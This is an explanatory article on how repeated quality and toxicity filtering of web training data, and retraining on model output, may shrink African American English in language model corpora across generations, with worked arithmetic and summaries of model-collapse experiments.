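# Dialect loss from repeated quality and toxicity filtering of language model training data

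## Dialects, text filters and training generations

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the open web. Since much of the web is spam, menus, duplicates and abuse, the people who build a corpus filter it before training. The filters also discard some honest writing. They are more likely to discard it when it is in African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use, or another non-standard variety than when it is in mainstream English, the socially dominant and standardized variety.

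A training generation is one round of assembling a corpus and training a model on it. The dispute is over whether the filters' bias compounds over several generations until a dialect has almost disappeared from the data, or whether the dialect suffers one loss and then stays at roughly the same level. The outcome depends a good deal on where the text for each new corpus comes from.

### African American English as a system

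Linguists regard AAE as a variety with its own rules, not as mainstream English with errors. The Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties" and rejected descriptions of it as slang or broken English. The resolution followed a public dispute over a school board's decision to take the variety into account when teaching standard English. AAE is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Not every Black American speaks it, and it varies by region. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, part of a web atlas of pidgin and creole languages, mentions local patterns in southwest Louisiana and in Appalachia in addition to a shared core.

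One feature of that core is the habitual *be*. Speakers put an uninflected *be* before a verb or other predicate to mark something that happens regularly, so *Sue be singing* means that Sue usually sings. For an action happening now, they would use a different form, as in *Sue runnin*, "Sue is running". *Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands* is good AAE for a remark about where churches usually have them, but speakers would not use *be* this way for one particular pool, because its location is fixed. People who were just careless with verb endings would have no reason to follow this restriction.

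AAE speakers may also omit the copula, the form of *be* that links a subject to what follows, as in *She a teacher*. The omission is optional: Green, in *Predicative noun phrases*, lists both *She a teacher* and *She is a teacher*, along with *I'm happy*, where the verb stays. Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, studied recordings of adolescent peer groups and working-class adults in Harlem. He found that they could drop the verb wherever standard English allows the short forms *'s* and *'re*, but kept it where standard English forbids them. For example, they kept the final *is* in *He's as nice as he says he is*, which can't be shortened in standard English. After *I*, the form *I'm* appeared in well over 99% of cases.

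Later linguists corrected Labov's rule without making the grammar less strict. *Variation in the English Auxiliary System* (2019), a set of University of Washington course slides, gives the counterexample *How old you think his baby*, where a speaker can omit *is* but could not contract it. Labov attributed the omission to pronunciation and Bender, in a doctoral thesis on the same feature, argued that it belongs to syntax, but *I hungry* is ungrammatical under both accounts.

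Both features appear in *She be telling people she eight*, an example from APiCS Online's *Uses of the habitual marker*, which means that she is always telling people she is eight. The sentence is complete to anyone who knows the grammar, but software tuned on mainstream English will detect a wrong verb form and a missing word.

### From the web to a corpus

Corpus building usually starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is updated with new crawls throughout the year. Builders extract the text from each page's code, remove menus and boilerplate, and then filter what remains. Projects differ in the details, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing such data, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous. A bias in one of the standard steps is therefore likely to appear in many corpora.

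*AICC* (2025), which presents a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), filters text in a fairly typical sequence of steps. It first removes exact duplicates. A language identifier then estimates the language of each page, and pages in languages other than the target are removed. The score a page must reach is a choice. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, ran two identifiers in sequence for its Portuguese corpus and required a score of 0.87 from the second. *AICC* then applies rules of thumb about quality, such as checks for heavy repetition, and uses blacklists to remove pages by web address or keyword. Finally, a fuzzy deduplication step compares short runs of words across documents to catch near-duplicates.

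Many builders add a classifier that has learned its standard from examples. In the Hindi corpus of *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a language model rates pages for educational quality and toxicity after they pass all the earlier stages. Quality filters and toxicity filters are the two kinds that matter most for dialect. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps text resembling a chosen standard of good or useful writing. A toxicity filter is a word list or classifier that removes text its makers consider offensive or abusive.

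*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an account of an openly documented family of models, describes "quality-aware upsampling", which repeats better-rated text in the training mix. A low-scoring page in dialect can therefore pass every filter and still end up with a smaller share of the mix.

Learned filters pick up bias against AAE from their training examples, without anyone writing a rule against the dialect. Builders often train a quality classifier on text they already regard as good, such as Wikipedia, where AAE is scarce. The classifier may then mark a page down for a sentence without *is*, much as it would for a typing error. Some quality filters measure perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a sequence of words is to a simple statistical model. *She eight* is surprising to a model trained on mainstream English. Toxicity classifiers learn from text labelled by human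 raters, so they pick up the judgments of raters who do not know the dialect or who look down on it. Word lists are cruder because they catch a listed word whoever wrote it, including a slur that the people it once targeted now use among themselves.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters on web text and found 13 of them more likely to remove AAE than mainstream English. But two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so the choice of reference text is a plausible cause of the disparity but cannot fully explain it.

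### Dialect share and relative retention

The dialect share is the fraction of documents in a corpus, or in a model's output, that are in a given dialect. Deas and colleagues used an automatic classifier to estimate this share for African American English (AAE). They found 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a web collection with relatively little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only highly educational pages.

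The other quantity is relative retention, written *r*. It is the fraction of dialect documents that a filter keeps, divided by the fraction of all other documents that it keeps:

r = (fraction of dialect documents kept) / (fraction of other documents kept)

Suppose a filter receives 100 dialect documents and 100 others, and keeps 60 of the dialect documents and 90 of the others. Relative retention, *r*, is 0.60 / 0.90, or about 0.67. Dividing by the retention rate of the other documents accounts for the large amount of text of all kinds that filters remove. If this filter had also kept only 60 of the other documents, the corpus would have shrunk without changing its make-up, and *r* would have been 1.

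The filter also multiplies the ratio of dialect documents to other documents by *r*, here from 1:1 to 60:90. If a dialect is rare, its share of all documents falls by nearly the same factor, so a dialect that made up 1% of the documents would make up about 0.67% after this filter. The invented figure is plausible, because Deas and colleagues give document counts for C4, a widely used web corpus, with and without its word list, and dividing those counts yields an *r* of about 0.68.

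A value like that is a real loss, but the dialect would be nearly eliminated only if the same loss were repeated many times. Whether that happens depends on how developers obtain their next corpus.

### Where a later corpus comes from

A developer can filter the raw crawl afresh or further filter a corpus that somebody else has already filtered. Dialect pages that an earlier team filtered out are still in the raw crawl, so the developer can find them again. The filtered corpus no longer contains those pages, and further filtering can only remove more.

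*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, combines refiltered text and text processed from raw records in a single corpus. It applies its own quality filter to the Turkish part of FineWeb2, an existing web corpus. For recent months that FineWeb2 does not cover, it takes raw records from Common Crawl and runs the whole sequence of processing steps. *Tucano 2 Cool* also combines sources, to avoid wasting resources on reprocessing older crawls. It uses ready-made datasets for those crawls and processes only crawls released after the datasets, mostly from 2025. Some English corpora also build on earlier ones. Deas and colleagues mark those in their survey that include C4 and apply further filtering.

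The remaining route is synthetic text, meaning text that a language model has written or rewritten. Developers train on it deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, use synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning in the later stages of Olmo 3's training. Synthetic text also enters corpora unintentionally, because people publish it on the web and the next crawl collects it. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025. They also warn that software for detecting such text may be unreliable, so the figure calls for some caution. If it is even roughly right, a developer who goes back to the raw crawl no longer gets purely human writing.

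A dialect can shrink without any filter deleting a page if it makes up a smaller share of a model's output than of its training data, and later models train on that output. The effect over later generations depends on whether synthetic text replaces the earlier data or is added to it. Under replacement, each generation trains only on text from the previous model. Under accumulation, each generation trains on the new synthetic text and all the earlier data, including the human text.

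### How two lines of research met

Concern about how automatic classifiers treat dialect first developed in work on detecting hate speech and abuse. Groups led by Maarten Sap and by Thomas Davidson both published on racial bias in such systems in 2019. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, cites Sap's group for the finding that hate-speech detectors disproportionately flag dialect features as toxic. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues documented a similar problem in training data when they found that the word list used to filter the C4 corpus disproportionately removed African American English (AAE). Bias in a corpus filter affects what every model trained on that corpus can learn from, whereas bias in a moderation tool affects only the posts run through it.

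The other line of research did not initially concern dialect. From 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, and then others, studied what happens when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. They reported that rare examples disappear from the data over successive generations. Researchers call the rare forms and text types in a distribution its tail. They call the general deterioration model collapse, though they do not agree on a definition of it. Jarvis and colleagues concede that the most dramatic version, in which a model's errors grow without limit, is often an artefact of experiments that replace the earlier data with new model output in each generation, which few developers would do.

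By 2026 some authors had connected the two concerns, since minority dialects often lie in the tail. Zaghouani, whose main case is Arabic, describes a "prestige drift" in which repeated processing replaces dialect words and constructions with their standard equivalents, too gradually for anyone to notice in a single exchange. Jarvis and colleagues argue that the filters used in automated curation may remove authentic but uncommon language while leaving synthetic text in. Zaghouani's paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, and Jarvis and colleagues are arguing a position, so the size of the effect on any actual dialect is still unknown.

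There are four competing accounts of how dialect loss develops over successive model generations. The first is that filtering compounds because each generation's filter is applied to the text the last one left, so even a modest bias removes almost all dialect text after enough generations. The second is that a fixed filter does not compound by itself if developers return to the raw crawl, because it then removes the same share of fresh text each time. The third is that the loss comes from generated text, because models write mostly standard English and their successors train on it. The fourth is that retained human text limits the loss, so the dialect share falls for a while and then levels off.

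## The case that repeated filtering nearly eliminates a dialect

On the pessimistic view, losses from filtering compound. If a model trained on the filtered text writes the material for the next corpus, and the developer filters that material too, the second filter removes some of the dialect that survived the first. Each later round removes some of what remains.

Jarvis and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that model collapse will reach low-resource communities first and hurt them most. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran related experiments in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, and in one of them a whole group of people disappeared from the output of a chain of image generators. Neither paper states the claim as a rule about filters, but the rule takes only a few lines to derive, and Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a closely related result in *Self-Consuming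 Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

### Why minority varieties might go first

Jarvis and colleagues define a low-resource community as one with little text in the datasets, or one without the money and computing power to collect text and train models. They list dialects among the things such a community could lose. They reason that a generative model tends to over-represent the dominant patterns in its training data. When its output enters the next corpus, those patterns become more common, and the next model exaggerates them further. Dialects are often already rare in the data, so a small further decline could eliminate them.

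Attempts to fix the problem could make it worse, because a detector meant to keep synthetic text out of a corpus is another filter that authentic dialect text must pass. Jarvis and colleagues cite the C4 word list as a precedent. Its roughly 400 entries kept out some of the worst slurs but also the writing of people trying to reclaim such words. They call the result value-lock, in which models bring back a word's outdated connotations after its speakers have abandoned them.

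They also expect synthetic text to make up a larger share of a poor community's writing than of a rich one's. They think that as generation gets cheaper, the amount of generated text may follow a community's population, while the amount of human text continues to follow its resources. Suppose two communities of equal size each put 100 generated pages online, and one has 900 human pages while the other has 100. Generated text is then 10% of the first community's pages and 50% of the second's, so the second would reach severe collapse sooner. It would still have a reason to generate more, because its share of the combined corpus would otherwise shrink as other communities generated theirs.

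On this account, the cultural harm comes in the intermediate generations, while the output is still good enough to influence people. A language model that had lost African American English would still write good mainstream English, so its developers might not notice the loss.

Jarvis and colleagues ran one experiment themselves, which they call preliminary, and it supports little of this argument. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of sentences in several languages, and then mixed in generated sentences. Indonesian and Albanian started with higher perplexity than English or French. After mixing, all the languages moved towards lower perplexity and began to overlap, which they interpreted as homogenization. But Swedish and Polish moved most, not the two languages they had named as examples of the tail. They also generated the same number of sentences for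 each language, so the experiment could not have shown one language crowding out another.

A more relevant study by Wang and colleagues, cited by Jarvis and colleagues, found that GPT-2 came to favour right-leaning media after repeated fine-tuning on a balanced set of US media texts. Repeated training can therefore introduce a political slant even when the original text is balanced.

Human languages also pass through generations of learners. In experiments that imitate this process, languages become more regular and easier to learn, but they can also lose useful distinctions unless something from outside restores them. Jarvis and colleagues discuss the possibility that some of what models lose might likewise be errors that nobody would miss. But the habitual *be* of AAE marks a useful distinction, and a model with few examples of it could easily drop it.

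### The compounding rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of dialect documents for each document of any other kind. One pass through the filter multiplies these odds by r. Now train a model on the filtered corpus and suppose that it reproduces its training distribution exactly, so that the odds in its output are the same as in the corpus. Filtering this output multiplies the odds by r again. After n rounds:

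odds after n rounds = rⁿ × starting odds

The share of a rare dialect follows nearly the same rule. With r = 0.7, about 17% of the original share remains after 5 rounds and about 3% after 10. Losing 95% of it takes ln 0.05 / ln r rounds, which is about 8 for r = 0.7 and 28 for r = 0.9. The figures in the table are calculated from the rule using four invented values of r.

| r | Share left after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Rounds to lose 95% |
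|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | about 58 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | about 28 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1.2% | about 13 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% | about 8 |

Deas and colleagues estimated that AAE makes up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, or 1.8 million documents in every billion. Ten rounds at r = 0.7 would leave about 51,000, or one document in roughly 20,000. The dialect never reaches zero under this rule, but a small enough sample could contain none of it by chance, and the next model would then have no examples to learn from.

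A modest bias in each filter can produce a value like 0.7, because most corpora go through several filters and their effects also multiply within a round. Two filters that each have a relative retention of 0.84 combine to about 0.7. If the model writes less dialect than its training data contained, each round removes more dialect than r alone accounts for.

The derivation also assumes that the model copies its training distribution faithfully, that no new human text is added, and that r stays the same in every round. For r to stay the same, the model's dialect text would have to keep failing the filter at the same rate, even though the model has learned only from text that passed. A method that ranks samples against each other comes closer to meeting this condition than a filter with a fixed threshold, because it rejects the lowest-ranked part of every batch, however good the batch is.

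### Selection among a model's own outputs

Ferbach and colleagues studied this kind of ranking, though with images in mind. They start from the fact that people choose among a model's outputs before publishing them. The image service Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user enlarges a favourite. Enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset, JourneyDB. Someone who asks a chatbot for several drafts and posts the best one makes a similar choice with text.

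In their model, each round has three steps:

1. Draw K samples independently from the current model.
2. Keep one of them at random, with better odds for those that have a higher reward. A reward is a number, R(x), that measures how much people or a scoring program like sample x. The chance of keeping x is e^R(x) divided by the sum of e^R for all K samples.
3. Repeat until there are enough kept samples, and train the next model on those.

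With K = 2 and a reward difference of 1, the higher-reward sample is selected about 73% of the time, so low-scoring samples regularly get through.

When K is very large, the probability of any sample x under the next model takes a simple form:

next p(x) = current p(x) × e^R(x) / (average of e^R in the current output)

Suppose all dialect text has reward R_d and all other text has reward R_o. The average is the same for both, so it cancels in their ratio, and each round multiplies the odds of dialect text by e^(R_d − R_o), which is the r in the compounding rule. A relative retention of 0.7 means the reward for dialect text is about 0.36 lower than for other text.

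In this model, a smaller K slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. For a rare dialect with the same reward gap, the selection formula multiplies its share by about 0.76 per round at K = 4 and 0.82 at K = 2. Losing 95% of the share would take about 15 rounds at K = 2 instead of 8.

The process doesn't stop halfway because the average in the formula keeps rising. Samples with an above-average e^R become more common and those below the average become rarer, which raises the average. A sample that was above it a few rounds ago may now be below it and start to decline. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K of at least two, the average rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^R, so it rises until no variance is left. By then even moderately good samples, which no rule excluded, have disappeared, and all the remaining output has the highest reward found in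 the first model's output.

When K is large, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same distribution as a single run of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots to people's ratings. In that run, the penalty for departing from the original model is proportional to 1/t, so each extra round weakens the penalty.

Their theorem also shows that if the first model has some chance of producing top-scoring output, the process ends with only that output, in its original proportions. If 1% of the top-scoring text is in AAE, the share of AAE settles at 1%. It goes to zero only if no AAE text can get the top score, which might happen with a scorer that deducts points for every missing *is*. The rⁿ rule treats all dialect documents as equally likely to fail, but in practice the lowest-scoring ones would go first, and the decline could flatten out well before the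 dialect was gone.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. In each round, they generated 50,000 images from the current model and kept 2,500. They computed rewards with an image classifier that had a test accuracy of 92.39%. In one experiment, they rewarded images based on the classifier's estimated probability that they showed a plane, and over ten rounds of retraining the model's output collapsed to planes.

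This result is not surprising, since they had asked for planes and the pressure was far stronger than in the dialect example. The reward ran from 0 to 5, so with large K, a single round would multiply the odds of a non-plane with reward 0 against a plane with reward 5 by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

A second experiment, which is a better parallel to quality filtering, used the classifier's confidence in its best guess as the reward, whatever the class. The class shares grew more and more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, even though the reward was not designed to favour any class. A quality classifier likewise has no explicit rule against AAE. Three independent runs gave similar results, and the class shares stayed roughly even only when the mix included real images.

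Precision, a measure of how realistic individual generated images are, went up in these experiments, so a developer who judged the model by the quality of single samples would have seen an improvement. But the standard measure of overall similarity to the real data got much worse, and Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of that to the unequal classes.

Tests on simple two-dimensional data compared only two samples at a time. Retraining only on the selected samples still collapsed the output to one of eight clusters, though the reward differences were large in these tests too.

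Who sets the reward also matters. Ferbach and colleagues mention a dataset of synthetic images rated by people who, according to its documentation, lacked diversity and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. If similar raters chose between passages of text, they could favor mainstream sentences over correct AAE ones.

### A group that fell to zero

Wyllie and colleagues used no quality filter, so any group that shrank did so through generation and retraining alone. They trained an image generator on a real dataset, then trained each new generator on the output of the previous one, for up to 40 generations. Alongside the generators, they trained a chain of classifiers, each using labels from the one before. To track representation, they drew 1,000 images from each generator and used a separate program to assign every image to a group.

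The most extreme result came from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities grouped as "male" and "not male". Men made up about 42% of the original photographs, but their share of the generated images fell to 0% within ten generations.

The other three datasets gave milder results. For two of them, Wyllie and colleagues created artificial groups by colouring pictures of digits red or green. In the set made from photographs of house numbers, one combination of colour and digit range grew from 42% of the images to about 60%. In the set made from handwritten digits, the images drifted towards a shape like an 8, but the two colours stayed nearly balanced. The fourth dataset, FairFace, contains faces balanced by race and gender. Its pictures deteriorated badly, but the group shares held steady. Those steady shares are weak evidence of stability, because the program that assigned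 race was only about 62% accurate even on real photographs.

Minority groups did not reliably disappear in Wyllie and colleagues' experiments, which Jarvis and colleagues cite in describing model collapse as "an erasure engine" for underrepresented communities. One group disappeared in one of four datasets, and Wyllie and colleagues say it is hard to predict which category will come to dominate. They chose "not male" as the favoured group in CelebA after seeing that the generators converged on it. The same generators also converged on faces labelled unattractive, although slightly more than half of the original photographs were labelled attractive. Varying the starting sizes of the two colour groups among the handwritten digits, from an even split to 90% against 10%, made little difference to the generated images.

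A filter biased against AAE would make the outcome more predictable because it disadvantages the same dialect every time. Without one, which group loses seems to depend on quirks of the generator and the data, and could differ from one chain to the next. Adding such a filter could therefore harm the dialect more than these experiments suggest, but they did not test it.

The speed of the collapse is another difficulty. Wyllie and colleagues judged that the CelebA images had lost all usefulness for training a classifier somewhere between the first and fifth generation. A developer would abandon a language model that broke down so quickly. The researchers describe their set-up as a worst case because all the synthetic data came from the immediately preceding models. Mixing in non-synthetic data greatly slowed the collapse, and a sampling method that balanced the groups preserved more of them.

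Their experiments with classifiers alone help the pessimistic case more, because they show how a decline can go undetected. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digit datasets dropped by 10–15% when they measured it against the original labels, but it was close to 100% when they measured it against the previous classifier's labels. A team that compares each new model only with the last one could miss a long decline in the same way.

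Wyllie and colleagues use the term disparity amplification for a process in which people who get poor results from a system stop using it, so later datasets contain less data from them. If AAE speakers stopped using services that misread them, those services would also supply less human AAE text, and training on human text would protect the dialect less. But Wyllie and colleagues simulated this departure by changing the mix of training data and did not observe real users leaving. No one knows how strong the effect would be for AAE.

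### From images to dialect text

None of these experiments used dialect text. They used faces, digits, everyday objects and abstract clusters, and the few that involved language used different national languages or political news. Jarvis and colleagues themselves complain that most experiments on collapse use theoretical models, highly controlled datasets or high-resource settings.

The switch from images to text is not much of a problem for Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, because the algebra works for any set of outputs with rewards attached. It matters more whether the theorem's premises hold. The version in which all output ends up with the highest reward assumes that each model trains only on selected output from the one before, that it can represent any distribution perfectly, and that the reward never changes. The theorem probably comes closest to real practice when developers train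 a model on a selection of its own output, as they sometimes do. Ferbach and colleagues cite work in which this improved performance. The theorem is much further from the construction of a large web corpus, where every crawl still adds pages written by people.

The theorem also assumes that samples come from the model's overall distribution, but most people who use a language model ask for something in particular. Jarvis and colleagues note that the user usually determines which language a multilingual model writes in, and that such a model is unlikely to collapse in the same way as one left to generate freely. A user who asks for AAE, or writes in it, could similarly get text that the model would rarely produce unprompted, though it might not be good AAE.

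Dialect also differs from the groups in the image experiments because it comes in degrees. Each CIFAR-10 picture belongs to one class, but a page may contain a single habitual *be* in otherwise mainstream prose, or AAE grammar in every sentence. If each extra feature lowers the score a little, repeated selection would favour pages with fewer AAE features. The number of AAE documents could then stay fairly stable for some time while the AAE grammar within them became rarer. The rⁿ rule counts whole documents, so it would not capture this loss, even if it overstated how fast those documents were disappearing.

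## Why repeating a fixed filter does not by itself compound the loss

A filter with a fixed cutoff scores each document and keeps it if the score is high enough. Neither the score nor the cutoff changes when the filter runs again, so a document that passes once will pass every time. The rⁿ rule doesn't fit this case because it multiplies the odds of dialect text by r on every pass, as if each pass were a new test with the same failure rate.

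This objection rests on the definition of a filter rather than on a published study of dialect. Its logic is sound, so the only thing to dispute is how often real pipelines meet its conditions.

### The same documents and a fresh crawl

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are in AAE. A filter keeps 35% of the AAE documents and 50% of the others, so r is 0.7. That leaves 350 AAE documents and 49,500 others, and the AAE share falls from 1% to about 0.70%. If the developer runs the same filter on these 49,850 documents, it removes nothing, because they all already scored above the cutoff. After ten runs the share is still about 0.70%, whereas the rⁿ rule would give about 0.03%.

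Now suppose the developer crawls the web every year, and each crawl brings in 100,000 new documents, 1,000 of them in AAE. The filter again keeps 350 of the AAE documents and 49,500 of the others. After ten years, the filtered crawls contain 3,500 AAE documents out of 498,500, which is still 0.70%. The filter is as biased in the tenth year as in the first, but the loss does not compound because each year's 30% cut starts from the 1% share in a new raw crawl, not from the 0.70% left the year before.

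The fresh-crawl case assumes that the web keeps the same mix of text from year to year. Both cases also assume that the filter judges each document on its own. Deduplication doesn't do this, because whether it keeps a page depends on what else is in the pool. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, first removed near-duplicates across 96 crawls together, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. In one old crawl they checked, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, so they deduplicated each crawl separately instead.

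Four things can make the loss compound again:

- The developer sets the cutoff as a percentage of whatever remains.
- Someone retrains the classifier on filtered text, or on labels from an earlier model.
- Developers stack different filters on one another.
- A language model regenerates the text between passes.

### Keeping the top half three times

This example assumes that a classifier's quality scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for AAE documents and for others, and that AAE documents score half a standard deviation lower on average. The gap is modest, since about 31% of AAE documents would still score above the average for other text. The developer keeps the top half of the 100,000 documents, then twice more keeps the top half of what is left. The table is calculated from these invented assumptions. Its cumulative ratio is the fraction of AAE documents kept so far divided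 by the fraction of other documents kept so far.

| Halvings | Documents left | AAE documents left | Cumulative ratio | Ratio under the rⁿ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | about 310 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 25,000 | about 121 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 12,500 | about 50 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The loss does compound, but more slowly than the rule predicts. The three halvings have individual relative retentions of 0.62, 0.78 and 0.82. The first removes most of the low-scoring AAE documents, and the ones left score much like the remaining mainstream text. The gap between the average AAE and mainstream scores shrinks from 0.50 standard deviations to 0.16 after one halving and 0.10 after two. Ten halvings would reduce the cumulative ratio to about 0.16, compared with 0.008 under the rule, and would leave fewer than one in a thousand of the original documents.

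With an unchanged classifier, keeping the top half three times gives the same result as keeping the top 12.5% once. The damage therefore depends on the total share of text kept, and extra rounds matter only because they reduce that share. With the same gap in scores, a single pass that keeps the top 10% would produce a ratio of about 0.37, so one strict pass can do more harm than several mild ones.

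Percentage cutoffs can also become stricter when a developer returns to the raw web, if the web has changed. Suppose the web gains 50,000 generated pages that all score higher than the original 100,000. A fixed cutoff at the old midpoint still keeps about 310 AAE documents, though they are now a smaller share of a larger corpus. A rule that keeps the top half selects 75,000 pages, including all 50,000 generated ones. The other 25,000 are human pages, and only about 121 of them are AAE documents.

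### How developers choose the cutoff

Two corpora from 2024 show the difference between filtering by a fixed score and filtering by a percentage. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these ratings, scored all of FineWeb with it, rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3. A page in a later crawl would have to meet the same cutoff, whatever else was in that crawl. The cutoff still removed most of the text. *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on another corpus built from FineWeb, reports that a cutoff of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, while a cutoff of 2 kept 5.4 trillion.

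In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built their corpus, DCLM-Baseline, by keeping the top 10% of documents as scored by fastText, a simple, fast text classifier. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instruction data, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were a random sample of web text that had passed only basic filters. Looser cutoffs gave worse models, with the score on their main set of benchmarks falling from 41.0 at 10% to 39.8 at 15% and 38.7 at 20%. These experiments did not measure dialect, but they show why a developer might choose a strict percentage.

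A cutoff set as a percentage can become a fixed score when another team reuses the classifier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, describes a case of this. The OLMo 2 team ran the DCLM classifier again on DCLM text, with a fixed cutoff of about 0.033, and kept roughly 65.6% of it. The second run removed documents only because the new cutoff was higher than the old one. The new cutoff keeps about the top 7% of the original pool, and a third run at 0.033 would remove nothing.

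More recent pipelines use both kinds of cutoff, and some of the largest rank their text into tiers. Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics and then divide each topic into 20 quality tiers of equal size. An AAE page about entertainment is therefore ranked against other entertainment pages, not against science articles. This may reduce the penalty for writing on an unacademic subject, but it does not reduce any penalty for AAE grammar.

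Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering in which each rule removed a share of what earlier rules had left. The team chose simple rules for its English web text by testing candidates on the remaining documents, applying a good one, and repeating until further removal no longer seemed worthwhile. The rules cut the text from 47.0 trillion tokens to 14.9 trillion. The team then ranked web text with a classifier and kept the best nine of 20 tiers, or 45% of the tokens.

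Reflection AI's tests also suggest a limit on how strict a filter should be. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest models, but keeping the top six worked best for the largest ones tested, so the team chose a wider selection for the final model, which was larger still. If other developers find the same, they may choose looser percentages for long training runs, because they would have to repeat a small selection too often.

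Choosing a classifier still leaves the cutoff to be chosen. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses multilingual versions of both the FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM classifiers, and keeps the top 10% of documents. A cutoff set as a score can also rise over time. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training small models, requires an educational score above 2.75 for its DCLM text in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second, so some text that qualifies for the first stage is excluded from the second.

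### Classifiers trained on filtered text or a model's labels

Retraining a classifier changes the scores. If a developer takes the good examples for next year's classifier from text that passed this year's filter, few of them will be in AAE, and the new classifier may penalize AAE more heavily. Suppose the gap in average scores widens from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 standard deviations over three generations. Keeping the top half of a fresh crawl each time would give relative retentions of about 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48. AAE's share of the filtered text would keep falling even though each fresh crawl contained as much AAE as the first.

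The gap doesn't have to widen. Li and colleagues took their examples of good text from outside the pool they were filtering, and a developer who reused those examples on a later crawl would get much the same classifier. We don't know how much the gap widens in practice, but several pipelines have the kind of dependence that could widen it.

FineWeb-Edu is one of them. Penedo and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 used a classifier trained on synthetic labels to select educational text for its training data. Llama 3 then supplied the labels for FineWeb-Edu, and a model trained on FineWeb-Edu could label the next corpus. In tests by Penedo and colleagues, models trained on FineWeb-Edu were worse at predicting a set of AAE tweets than models trained on the broader FineWeb. This loss from one round of filtering does not prove that such a model would give AAE pages lower ratings, though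 a model that predicts a dialect less well seems more likely to treat its grammar as errors.

Reflection AI's new classifier depended partly on an old one. A language model labelled several hundred thousand documents drawn from a sample of 522 million. The sampling method that performed best favoured documents that an earlier in-house classifier had given middling or high scores. Documents that the earlier classifier had wrongly scored low would therefore be less likely to appear among the new examples. The team kept a core of documents in their natural proportions, which should limit the problem.

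The dependence is stronger in *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026), which drew 200,000 documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu, had GPT-4.1-mini compare passages in pairs, and trained a scoring model on its choices. Deas and colleagues found so little AAE in filtered web text that the sample probably contained very few AAE documents. The scoring model could hardly have learned from them what good educational writing in AAE looks like.

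### Different filters on top of one another

When a developer adds a different filter, the combined relative retention depends on how much the two filters' decisions overlap. If each filter has a relative retention of 0.7 and both keep exactly the same documents, the second removes nothing and the combined figure is still 0.7. If their decisions are independent within each group of documents, the combined figure is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

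Garrod and colleagues' corpus shows how little different quality scores can overlap in the documents they keep. They started with 322 million documents from text that had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, and kept only those that scored above the median for each of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. About 52 million documents, or 16.12%, passed. Half would have passed if the three scores had been identical, and 12.5% if they had been unrelated, so each score removed many documents that the others would have kept.

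A model trained on the result did slightly better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu, averaging 39.0% accuracy across nine benchmarks against 38.1%. Each model was trained only once, so the difference may partly be luck. Still, the higher average would give a developer a reason to add another filter, but no reason to check its effect on dialect.

General-purpose quality classifiers disagree too. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-quality documents according to the FineWeb-Edu classifier with the top 1,000 according to the DCLM classifier, and found only 368 domains on both lists. Reflection AI tested both classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult pages that people had judged good or bad. The DCLM classifier scored 0.65 and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 0.52, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

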